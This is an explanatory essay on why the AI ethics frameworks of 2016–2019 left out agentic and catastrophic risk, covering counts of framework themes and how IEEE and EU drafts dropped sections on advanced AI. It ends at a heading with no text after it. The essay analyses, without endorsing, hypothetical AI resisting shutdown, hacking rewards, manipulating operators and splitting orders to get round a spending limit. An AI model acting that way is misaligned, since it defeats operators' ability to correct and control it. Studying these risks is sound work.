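# Why the first AI ethics frameworks (2016–2019) left out agentic and catastrophic risk

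## The frameworks of 2016–2019 and the risks in question

An AI ethics framework is a document in which an organisation sets out principles for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups published dozens of them between 2016 and 2019. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places these years in the era of "AI Principles". The term "first-wave framework" refers to the non-binding principles and guidelines from those four years. A typical issuer promises, or asks developers, to treat people fairly, explain automated decisions, protect personal data and answer for what goes wrong. Most issuers wrote little or nothing about AI systems that escape human control, or about harm on a very large scale. Legislators have since taken up both subjects, and people who took part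 in the discussions at the time disagree about why the first frameworks did not.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted 84 AI ethics documents, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The count included parliamentary inquiries and research reports as well as lists of principles, so the category is loosely defined.

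Several pressures produced the boom. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to how widely organisations had begun to use AI, to growing reports of dubious practice (often unwitting), and to a "race for ethical leadership". Smuha had coordinated the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). Jobin and colleagues added public fears about jobs, misuse and bias, and each issuer's interest in shaping AI ethics to suit its own priorities. Principles were also quick to write. The AI HLEG, which could not make binding rules, published its guidelines about nine months after it began.

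The main texts, with a few others that show the range of issuers, are:

- October 2016: the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*
- December 2016: *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1, from the engineers' association IEEE (version 2 came out in December 2017 and the First Edition in March 2019)
- January 2017: the Asilomar Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised; the institute is a US non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk
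- April 2018: the charter of the AI company OpenAI
- May 2018: the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, from Amnesty International and Access Now
- June 2018: Google's AI principles
- December 2018: the Montréal Declaration, from the Université de Montréal
- April 2019: the AI HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*
- May 2019: the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)

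### Four terms that overlap

Agentic risk is the risk from an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an autonomous agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the power grid.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, the collapse of critical systems or human extinction. An example would be the risk that someone builds and releases a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help.

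The control problem is how to ensure that a capable AI system does what people intend and that people can correct it or shut it down. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explained why shutting a system down might be hard. If a system picks whichever actions best complete its task, then anything that would stop it from working on the task is an obstacle, including its own off switch, even if the system has no fear of death or wish to survive.

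Near-term harms are those caused by AI systems already in use, and they include discrimination, surveillance and opaque decisions. For example, a court program might wrongly rate a defendant as likely to reoffend.

It is tempting to line these up as "small harms now" against "agents and catastrophes later", and a good deal of the debate has run that way. But the size of a harm and the presence of an agent are separate matters:

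| | Limited harm | Harm on a very large scale |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts | An office robot knocks over a vase on the shortest route to a box | An agent that runs a national power grid overloads it |
| No agent acts | A scoring program misjudges a defendant | A person builds and releases a virus with a chatbot's help |

How soon a risk might arise is a separate question from whether it is agentic or catastrophic. For example, an AI agent asked to tidy a mailbox today may delete messages the user needed, which is an agentic harm that is minor and near-term.

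A fifth term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Committees that argued about the future often argued about AGI. But someone can think AGI is centuries away and still worry about the agent on the power grid. A committee therefore did not address agentic or catastrophic risk by dismissing AGI, though its members may have felt that they had.

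### Three ways to leave something out

"Left out" can mean that nobody on the committee raised the risk, that somebody raised it but the committee shortened the passage, softened it or moved it somewhere less prominent, or that somebody raised it and the committee removed it entirely from the final text.

The journalists Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that a whole section on long-term risks disappeared from the AI HLEG's guidelines, leaving only a hint in a footnote.

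Each history points to different causes and calls for different evidence. If no one raised the problem, members probably did not know of it, did not think it belonged to their task, or had no one to press for it. If it was raised and then cut, at least one member knew and cared about it, but something outweighed that member's concern. The problem is missing from the final text in both cases, so telling them apart requires drafts, minutes or witnesses.

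### What a committee could have read by 2017

The worry that machines could outgrow human control predates the frameworks by decades. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Between 2014 and 2016, three accessible works brought the subject beyond a small circle.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine need not share human values. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and keep itself running. A machine far more capable than people could then destroy them without malice while pursuing something trivial. The book is mostly about hypothetical machines, and a regulator in 2016 would have found little in it to inspect or enforce, but it was well known. *White House submissions and report on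 AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control problem, records that Barack Obama took questions about the book from *Wired* while he was president.

The second work was an open letter of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015), and the total number of signatories later passed 11,000. They include the heads of AI research at Facebook and Microsoft, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. These names are weaker evidence of alarm than they look, because the letter is short and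 mild. It calls for research on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. One signatory, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in a 2016 article that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

The attached paper, by Russell and colleagues, contained the stronger material. It divided the research into short-term and long-term priorities and used the same four headings for both, which were verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security, and control (I built it wrong, so can I fix it?). The short-term section on control discussed how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver, while the long-term one discussed "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown, and the tendency of goal-directed systems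 to acquire resources. The paper also covered privacy, liability, unemployment and autonomous weapons, so a drafter who consulted it on any of those topics would have come across the control problem a few pages later.

They argued that even a low chance of AI surpassing people in most cognitive tasks justifies a modest investment in long-term work, as long as that chance is non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They also acknowledged doubters, quoting a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, whose members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. The argument supports funding research, but it is less clear whether it supports including a clause in a set of ethical guidelines, because space in a short document is scarcer than grant money.

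*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was written for engineers. It uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot breaks a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects). It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to decide what to throw away when it can rarely ask the owners (scalable oversight). It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

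*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately set aside superintelligence because the researchers thought extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations to a person has fairly limited power to do harm, whereas one that directly controls, say, an industrial process can do harm "that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee". They expected autonomy to increase. Their argument is close to the later policy argument about AI agents, and it does not assume AGI. They were more guarded about larger accidents, and called the risk difficult to gauge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases, partly to identify what the original scheme had missed.

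*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems. It supported work on them but left them to others. The list resembles the topics of a first-wave framework, which makes it relevant to the split that followed.

A committee may not have read a text just because it was available, but one government certainly received this material. In 2016 the White House science office held a workshop on safety and control and invited public comments on AI. MIRI later published extracts from the replies. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to interrupt a system that has an incentive to resist. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the list in *Concrete Problems*. In its reply, the AAAI called for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and warned about systems that act faster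 than people can monitor, but also said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

The US Chamber of Commerce was more dismissive, and attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines can become sentient. That misses the argument in Russell and colleagues' paper, which does not depend on sentience. Both sides of the argument had reached officials before the White House published its report that October. We can't tell from MIRI's extracts how common either view was among the respondents, because MIRI chose passages that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes.

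### What AI could do, and what was in the news

AI in 2016 was improving fast at narrow tasks. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a person. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Developers used similar methods for speech recognition, translation, film recommendations and targeted advertising. But each system was built for one kind of job, and none could take an open-ended instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write several passable paragraphs, in February 2019, after many of the frameworks had been published.

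Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence issued its first report in September 2016. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the study's panel looked at eight areas in which AI was already starting to affect city life. On the larger fears about AI, the news site GeekWire quoted the panel as saying, "No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed". That was a fair description of 2016. The panel also predicted that such machines were unlikely in the near future.

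Some agents were already in use. Trading programs bought and sold shares faster than anyone could follow, and companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. People could treat such cases as ordinary product safety problems, without any general idea of agentic risk.

Near-term harm, meanwhile, was in the headlines. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. In records from one Florida county, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk rating. The program's vendor disputed the method and replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In March 2018 newspapers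 revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. This was more a scandal about data than about AI, but it added to the same unease. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, introduced heavy fines and restrictions on fully automated decisions.

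Anyone drafting principles in 2018 could point to victims, leaked files and a new statute when addressing existing harms, but the case for agentic and catastrophic risk rested on a philosopher's book, a research agenda and a hypothetical robot.

### Eight candidate explanations

That contrast is compatible with several accounts of what happened inside the committees, and at least eight are worth testing. More than one can be true, and their importance may differ between the IEEE, the AI HLEG and a company's ethics team.

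- Membership: few or none of the people on the committees worked on the control problem. If this is right, committees that did include such people should have produced different texts.
- Discipline: lawyers, philosophers and engineers each bring a stock of familiar problems, and control was not yet among them. The view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that what people count as an important problem in AI ethics often depends on the context they come from.
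- Industry interest: companies wanted soft principles, and may have engaged in "ethics washing", which means sponsoring ethical debate in order to delay or avoid binding rules. This accounts well for weak wording. It accounts less well for silence about distant catastrophes, which would have cost a company less to mention than a ban on face recognition.
- Sincere judgement: members considered the risk and found it too remote or too speculative to include. On what they knew, they may have been reasonable.
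- Limited room on the agenda: institutions attend to only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call the process that selects them agenda-setting. Attention to bias may have reduced the attention left for control, an effect known as crowding out.
- The need for consensus: the AI HLEG's rules, as Smuha describes them, called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if that failed. Such a rule tends to weaken whatever members dispute most, whichever side has the better argument.
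- Mandate: the Commission asked the AI HLEG for guidance that people who build and deploy AI could put into practice. A group with that task might pass over future systems even if every member worried about them.
- Weak pressure: those who worried about control may have put their effort elsewhere. When Elon Musk gave $10 million in support of the 2015 open letter, the money was for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

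## What counts of the guideline texts show

Researchers started counting the themes in these frameworks while organisations were still publishing them. They used content analysis, which means collecting the texts, choosing a list of themes and marking which themes each text contains. The results show fairly clearly what most issuers wrote about. They are less reliable on what issuers left out, because researchers can only record a theme as missing if it is on their list.

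### The themes at the top

Jobin and colleagues gathered their 84 documents from four online collections, Google searches and the documents' own references, and stopped adding new ones in April 2019. They included only texts in five European languages. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 into eleven groups. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability, dignity and solidarity were the least common, with solidarity in only 6.

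*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared a smaller sample of 22 major guidelines against a finer list of 22 topics. A guideline got a tick for a topic if at least one paragraph explicitly discussed it. Passing mentions counted only in documents too short to contain anything else. Privacy and fairness each had 18 ticks, and accountability had 17. Transparency, the common good, and "safety, cybersecurity" (a single row) had 16 each, and "human oversight, control, auditing" had 12. Only two guidelines discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as its energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data.

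*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes, with much the same result. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97 percent, safety and security in 81 percent and human control of technology in 69 percent. The agreement between the counts is a little less impressive than it looks, because their samples overlap. The Asilomar Principles and Google's principles, for example, appear in several of the counts.

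Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, checked 112 documents from 2016 to mid-2019 for 25 topics and recorded how deeply each document covered them. Public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did and engaged more with law. Hagendorff also found narrower coverage in industry texts, which averaged 9.1 topics, against 10.8 for texts from academic groups. The industry average falls to 6.8 without two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which are far longer than anything else in that group. So a company that omitted the control problem usually omitted many other topics too, and the omission is weak evidence of what it thought about control in particular.

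In *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents and identified 17 principles. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, 96 percent of the documents described values that developers and users should consider, while only 2 percent recommended practical methods and 4.5 percent proposed legally binding rules. The shortage of methods matters for the control problem because almost everyone agrees that a machine should do what people intend, and the difficulty is mostly in building one that does. The documents contained little guidance on building any kind of system, including a fair one.

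### Whether anyone counted AGI

AGI, loss of control and catastrophe are not among the leading themes in any of these counts. Hagendorff remarked on this, then changed his mind about how much it mattered.

Hagendorff's preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), covered 21 guidelines. Hagendorff wrote that the "most striking" omission was that none of them discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", although other writers had discussed both thoroughly. In the published version, Hagendorff separated omissions that had no good reason from those that "can be justified". The first group included political abuse of AI and AI's hidden social and environmental harms. The second included AGI and machine consciousness, because Hagendorff considered them "purely speculative". Hagendorff added that guidelines could still have discussed whether to prohibit some lines of research,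 since a significant part of the AI community considers AGI and its dangers likely.

The published list of missing topics includes AGI but describes its absence as excusable. Existential threats appear only as a danger that some people associate with AGI. The list has many other entries, including the lack of diversity among AI researchers, industry's funding of university research, and the question of where algorithms make better or worse decisions than people.

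Both versions overstate the gap. Most of the guidelines did not discuss these dangers, but the sample includes OpenAI's charter, whose main subject is AGI, and the Asilomar Principles, one of which concerns catastrophic and existential risks. Hagendorff also dates the AI HLEG's text to 2018. This suggests that the sample includes the consultation draft, which still had a section on longer-term concerns.

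The table behind Hagendorff's paper covers 22 topics, but not AGI, catastrophe or loss of control, so the paper's mistaken remark about AGI does not come from the tally. OpenAI's charter gets ticks for only 4 of the 22 topics, the lowest score in the sample, and Hagendorff describes it as "several short principles for the ethical use of AI". The charter scores so low because it is mostly about how to develop AGI safely, and the table has no row for that.

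Something similar happened in the larger review, by Jobin and colleagues, which also included both texts. Their synthesis cites OpenAI's charter for calls to benefit humanity, avoid concentrations of power and set industry standards, and the Asilomar Principles on cyberwarfare, cooperation and the mitigation of risk. This is correct, but it doesn't show that either text deals with machines more capable than people. The team drew its first round of tags from the documents themselves, which should catch unexpected subjects. It then took its categories for the principles from the literature of normative ethics, which has long covered justice and autonomy but not machines that resist being switched off. About two thirds of the original tags did not concern ethical principles, and a warning about a technical danger could easily have been among them.

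*Worldwide AI Ethics* comes closer, since it classifies each document as concerned with the short term, the long term or both. But these categories record a time horizon rather than a kind of risk, so a paragraph on unemployment in 2040 would count as long-term. Fjeld and colleagues' scheme has the same drawback in a comparable entry, "consideration of long term effects", which they treat as part of professional responsibility.

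### What "safety", "non-maleficence" and "human control" meant

The guidelines might still have covered the control problem under another name. Most guidelines in every count mentioned safety or avoiding harm, and more than half of those in Hagendorff's and Fjeld's samples mentioned human control. Whether these passages cover the control problem depends on what the drafters had in mind.

Non-maleficence is the broadest of the terms. Jobin and colleagues grouped the tags for security, safety, harm, protection, precaution and prevention under it, so a document that promised only to keep hackers out would count. They found that issuers mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily harm. Less common were loss of trust, loss of skills, damage to infrastructure, harm to long-term social well-being, and the worry that technology might outpace regulation. Some issuers warned about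 deliberate misuse, including cyberwarfare. In Hagendorff's sample, 8 of the 22 guidelines dealt with military use, dual use (civilian technology that also serves hostile ends) or an AI arms race. The guidelines therefore did sometimes address large-scale harm, but usually harm caused by people.

"Safety" generally meant that a system works properly and does not cause unintended harm, while "security" meant that outsiders cannot tamper with it. Fjeld and colleagues separated the two within their theme, whereas Hagendorff gave them a single row. Requiring a system to work properly leaves out much of the control problem, because a system can do so and still be the wrong one to build. For example, a cleaning robot can work properly and still break a vase, and making it more reliable would not prevent this. Requiring it to avoid unintended harm does cover the vase, but a guideline that stops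 there does not help an engineer foresee such harm in a system that chooses its own route to a goal.

"Human control" usually concerned decisions about people. Two of the principles that Fjeld and colleagues placed under this heading are that people should be able to have a human review an automated decision, and that they should be able to opt out of automated decisions. The remaining references were general statements that people should stay in charge. Jobin and colleagues found freedom and autonomy in 34 documents, but "autonomy" there meant people's freedom to choose, to consent and to withdraw consent, not how independently a machine acts.

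Human review works when a system makes one decision at a time and the reviewer can understand it, reverse it and take as long as necessary, as with a refused loan. Those conditions don't hold for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in an hour, each depending on the last, because by the time someone objects to step 40, its consequences may have spread to later steps.

A reader of a principle such as "AI systems should remain under human control" would have had no hint that control was an unsolved problem that someone needed to work on. A defender of the guidelines could fairly reply that the sentence states the aim of the control problem in full, that it applies to every system, including ones nobody has built yet, and that ethical principles are supposed to be general. Nobody expects a privacy principle to explain encryption, for example. But engineers in 2018 already knew how to encrypt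 data, whereas they did not know how to guarantee that a very capable agent would accept correction.

### An agent in the glossary

The AI HLEG's guidelines of April 2019 come close to the subject of agentic risk but do not take it up. Their glossary defines an AI system as one that people design and that, given a complex goal, perceives its environment, interprets the data it collects, and acts by "deciding the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal". This resembles the account of a rational agent in the standard AI textbook, which Stuart Russell co-wrote. Russell and colleagues' argument about off switches also starts from this idea of an agent.

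Suppose that a supermarket chain gives an AI system the goal of keeping its shelves full as cheaply as possible, and allows it to place orders. The system fits the glossary's definition exactly. Much of the group's guidance, however, is about matters such as whether the data are biased, whether the company can explain a decision to the person it affects, and whether that person can contest it. These are good questions about a program that scores loan applicants, where each applicant gets one score and a clerk can look at it again. They have little bearing on the ordering system. There, the chain would want to know:

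- whether the system might get round its spending limit, for example by splitting one large order into several small ones
- how many orders it could place before anyone noticed a mistake
- what would happen to suppliers and contracts if someone shut it down halfway through

Some of the guidance helps with this. The group wanted developers to have a fallback plan, such as handing over to a human operator when something goes wrong. Its checklist for developers includes a question about a "stop button" and another about whether self-learning or autonomous systems have more specific oversight. But the checklist covers whether there is a button and what it does, so a developer could truthfully answer yes without considering whether the system's goal gives it a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. That worry would have been far-fetched for an ordering system in 2019, but a worry about the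 spending limit would not have been, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already described systems that satisfy the letter of an objective and defeat its purpose.

The mismatch may have arisen innocently, because the group defined the field as the textbooks did and then advised on the part of it that was in use. A definition of AI has to cover the whole field, and "action" is broad enough to include labelling an email. Most AI systems that organisations used in 2019 produced labels, scores and recommendations, and the Commission had asked for guidance that people could put into practice. The principles still formally applied to agents, but the practical questions mostly fitted other kinds of system.

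### From gaps to reasons

A tick in a table shows that a text mentions a theme, but not how much the theme mattered. In Hagendorff's sample, the shortest text, Microsoft's list of principles, is 75 words long, and the longest, the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, is 108,092. A tick for fairness counts the same in both. If someone added a row for catastrophic risk, a text with a chapter on the subject and a text with half a sentence on it would each get one tick.

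For long reports, Jobin and colleagues often analysed only the list of principles or recommendations. They used the recommendations from the White House report of 2016 and the general principles from the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. They also used the section on ethical principles from the AI HLEG's guidelines, but the group's brief hint about longer-term concerns appears outside that section. Analysing only these parts was sensible for a study of principles, but if a committee discussed advanced AI in the body of its report, that discussion might not have been counted.

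Even a perfect count would not show why a theme is missing. Hagendorff suggested two possible reasons. The first was that computer scientists wrote most of the guidelines, and that philosophers or others from "speculative disciplines" would have been more likely to discuss AGI. This does not fit the sample very well. The philosopher Luciano Floridi led the work on one of the 22 texts, AI4People's framework, and four more came from the AI Now Institute, whose researchers study the social effects of technology. The second suggestion was that the most common topics, such as accountability, fairness and privacy, were problems for which engineers had already developed technical fixes, or could. Companies were by then offering software to detect bias, but nobody could offer a similar tool for the control problem. But the same topics were also in the newspapers and, in the case of privacy, in a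 new European law, so the tools may have been a result of the attention and not its cause.

The counts cast some doubt on two of the eight explanations. If drafters left out agentic and catastrophic risk because it was remote and speculative, they should have included harms that were already happening, but they left out several of those too. In 2018 data labellers were earning low wages and computing centres were using a great deal of electricity, and Hagendorff found almost nothing about either in the guidelines. Remoteness may still be one reason drafters left out the control problem, but it doesn't explain these other omissions.

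The other explanation is limited room, but even a short document has space to mention unlikely dangers. The Asilomar Principles cover 12 of Hagendorff's 22 topics, as well as catastrophic risk, in only 646 words, while a 34,017-word report on the malicious use of AI covers 8 of the topics. If room was the constraint, it must have been room in the drafters' discussions, where someone had to raise each topic and the group needed enough time to agree on it.

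## What was cut between drafts: the IEEE and EU guidelines

Successive drafts can show whether a committee raised a subject and then cut it, which a count of finished texts cannot. Both the IEEE and the AI HLEG published their drafts, and people in both bodies raised the control problem. The IEEE printed a chapter on it twice, then left it out of the First Edition. The AI HLEG published a section on it for consultation, then cut that section to about a third of its length, counting footnotes.

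### The IEEE's chapter on advanced AI

Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was a draft for public discussion. More than a hundred people contributed, and each of eight committees wrote its own section. The fourth section, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", is seven pages long. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. The executive summary lists this committee's main issues along with those of the other seven.

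The committee started with objective functions, the formulas that many AI systems use to score outcomes and look for the highest-scoring one. If the formula leaves out something that people care about, the system has no reason to protect it. The committee took examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published six months earlier. It then added the argument, from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that a sufficiently capable system will probably gather resources and protect itself unless its objective function discourages this. The committee expected these problems to get worse as systems became more capable, and wanted research teams to put significantly more effort into safety as that happened.

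It set every AI research team five goals:

- contribute to research on known safety problems
- make systems whose reasoning the operators can understand
- build secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe
- make systems fail gracefully when their inputs, surroundings or abilities change unexpectedly
- make systems corrigible, ideally to the point of helping operators to shut them down and modify them

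The committee also worried that safety would be hard to add later, and compared AI with the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start, which saves memory. This left C programs open to buffer overflows, in which data spill past the space set aside for them, and attackers were still exploiting these in 2016. The committee thought C's developers might have avoided the problem if they had considered security at the time. It said AI teams should likewise choose methods that lead to systems they can align with people's interests, because switching methods late may be difficult.

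The committee called this "safe by design" and gave a useful test for it. A system fails the test if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only their restrictions on what it can do stop it from doing so. The committee favoured restrictions and monitors, but only as a backup. A system that fails this test could still pass the AI HLEG's later checklist, which included a question about a stop button.

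The rest of the chapter is about organisations. The committee recommended that teams trying to build very capable autonomous systems have review boards of impartial experts, who would be involved from the start and decide in advance which events called for a special review. Its examples were a system that does far better than expected, one that rapidly improves itself and one that fails to accept correction. It also said that researchers who thought their lab was falling behind on safety should be able to tell the wider field without fear of retribution. The committee wanted labs to share safety research freely but was less sure about sharing other results, since disclosure could carry risks.

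The chapter covers agentic risk thoroughly but is vaguer about catastrophic risk. The committee compared AI's possible effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and warned that a good outcome was not guaranteed, but it did not mention extinction or describe any particular catastrophe. It also framed everything around AGI and superintelligence, although much of the advice would apply to a far weaker agent, such as the supermarket's ordering system. A reader who thought AGI was centuries away could have skipped the chapter because of its title.

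Every recommendation in version 1 was a "candidate" one, and the organisers invited comments until March 2017, so including the chapter did not mean that the IEEE had endorsed it. The chapter also stood apart from the rest of the document, whose opening principles cover human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness, but not keeping control of a very capable system. Because each chapter had its own committee, specialists could write what they liked without having to persuade the others, but the whole subject could also be removed by cutting one chapter.

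### Missing "for timing reasons"

The committee kept its chapter in version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2017, and made it longer. Version 2 also widened the intended audience from "every technologist", whom version 1 had set out to educate, to "every stakeholder" involved in designing and developing the technology. The chapter was full of instructions to AI research teams, so it fitted version 1's purpose slightly better, but nothing in version 2 suggests that anyone wanted to remove it.

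The chapter is missing from the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in March 2019. The acknowledgements thank the committees on AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), whose chapters the organisers could not include "for timing reasons". Those chapters still had to complete a review and be accepted by the IEEE before they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication.

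The AGI committee had produced a full chapter in 2016 and revised it in 2017, so a late start does not explain the delay. Four of the First Edition's eleven chapters even cover subjects that had no section in version 1: classical ethics, well-being, policy, and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion). A lack of space doesn't explain the delay either, because the First Edition runs to nearly 300 pages.

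The review process may explain more. Version 1 was an invitation to comment, but the organisers described the First Edition as "distilling the consensus" of everyone who had worked on it. A chapter could easily be ready for comment and then fail to win consensus, without anyone having set out to remove it. The evidence from the other missing chapters is ambiguous. The absence of autonomous weapons, a bitterly contested subject, suggests that difficult chapters took longer to approve, but the absence of extended reality, which was much less contentious, suggests ordinary lateness.

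Cutting the weapons chapter also removed warnings relevant to agentic and catastrophic risk. In version 1, the weapons committee had warned that automation encourages conflicts to escalate rapidly, that learning systems make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, and that removing people from battlefield decisions can lead to unintended violence. The First Edition therefore lacked both of the earlier chapters that dealt most directly with machines acting on their own.

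The First Edition still touches on the subject. Its executive summary mentions risks to the security of critical infrastructure and possible long-term harm to society's well-being. It also calls for governments and industry to decide which operations people should never delegate to a machine. However, the introduction refers to "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'", and the summary of the chapter on classical ethics refers to the "alleged potential" of machines for autonomy. This wording might mean the organisers had grown more sceptical about advanced AI, but people who dislike hype also write this way, and many of them worry about AI.

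No later edition or separate IEEE publication containing the chapter is known, though an obscure one could exist. The initiative continued, and its executive committee agreed on a second phase in 2023. The IEEE page for this phase, Global Initiative 2.0, lists plans for standards on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), toolkits for industry and government, and a community of "AI Safety Champions". The organisers also want AI developers to adopt a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design". These ideas sound much like the 2016 chapter, but the page does not mention the chapter or AGI.

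Another IEEE group started work on safeguards for AI models in November 2023. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), a paper by its members, says that an American executive order on AI, issued days before their first meeting, gave them an important push. The IEEE had thus returned to part of the subject, this time by drafting a technical standard rather than ethics guidelines.

### AI4People's five principles

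The IEEE's work reached the European Union in a much reduced form, by way of AI4People, the project that Floridi led. AI4People published its framework in 2018, and some of the people who wrote it also sat on the AI HLEG. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) describes the method. AI4People collected nine principles from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, and 36 more from five other sources:

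- the Asilomar Principles
- the Montréal Declaration, in its 2017 version
- the general principles in version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies had founded

AI4People then sorted all of these under four headings from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's choices) and justice (treat people fairly). It added a fifth, explicability, which covers both whether people can understand a system and who is accountable for it.

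AI4People used only the general principles from version 2, not the separate chapter on AGI, so most of the IEEE's material on the control problem never entered this process. That left the Asilomar Principles as the main source on advanced AI. Five of the 23 principles concern longer-term issues, including catastrophic risks and self-improving systems.

AI4People still includes "capability caution" in the heading of its discussion of non-maleficence, next to privacy and security, and mentions Asilomar's warnings about an arms race and about AI that recursively improves itself. But in the Asilomar text, "capability caution" means that people should not assume that AI will stop improving at some particular level. Under a heading about avoiding harm, it reads more like uncontroversial advice to be careful with powerful technology, which leaves out the reason for taking very capable systems seriously.

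Medical principles may have made it easier to lose sight of the risk that an AI system could resist being shut down. They suit a doctor deciding how to treat a patient. A drug can have terrible side effects, but it does not pursue a goal or get in the way when the doctor withdraws it. "Do no harm" applies to an AI system that resists shutdown, since such a system might do harm, but a reader would not learn from the principle that shutting the system down could be the difficult part.

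The AI HLEG adopted all five principles in its draft of December 2018 because it saw benefits in bringing so many lists together. Under non-maleficence, the draft discussed physical, psychological, financial and social harm, discrimination, manipulation, ideological polarisation, vulnerable people, animals and the environment, but it no longer mentioned self-improving AI. The principle of autonomy promised people "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", which could have led to the control problem, but the group explained it in terms of rights to know about automated decisions, to opt out and to withdraw.

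Merging principles under broader headings doesn't fully explain why advanced AI didn't get its own requirement in the EU draft. AI4People had also put privacy under non-maleficence, but the EU group made privacy one of its ten requirements, with its own explanation, because members wrote down what non-maleficence meant in practice. Nobody did the same for advanced AI, which appeared instead at the end of a list of concerns.

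### From red lines to longer-term concerns

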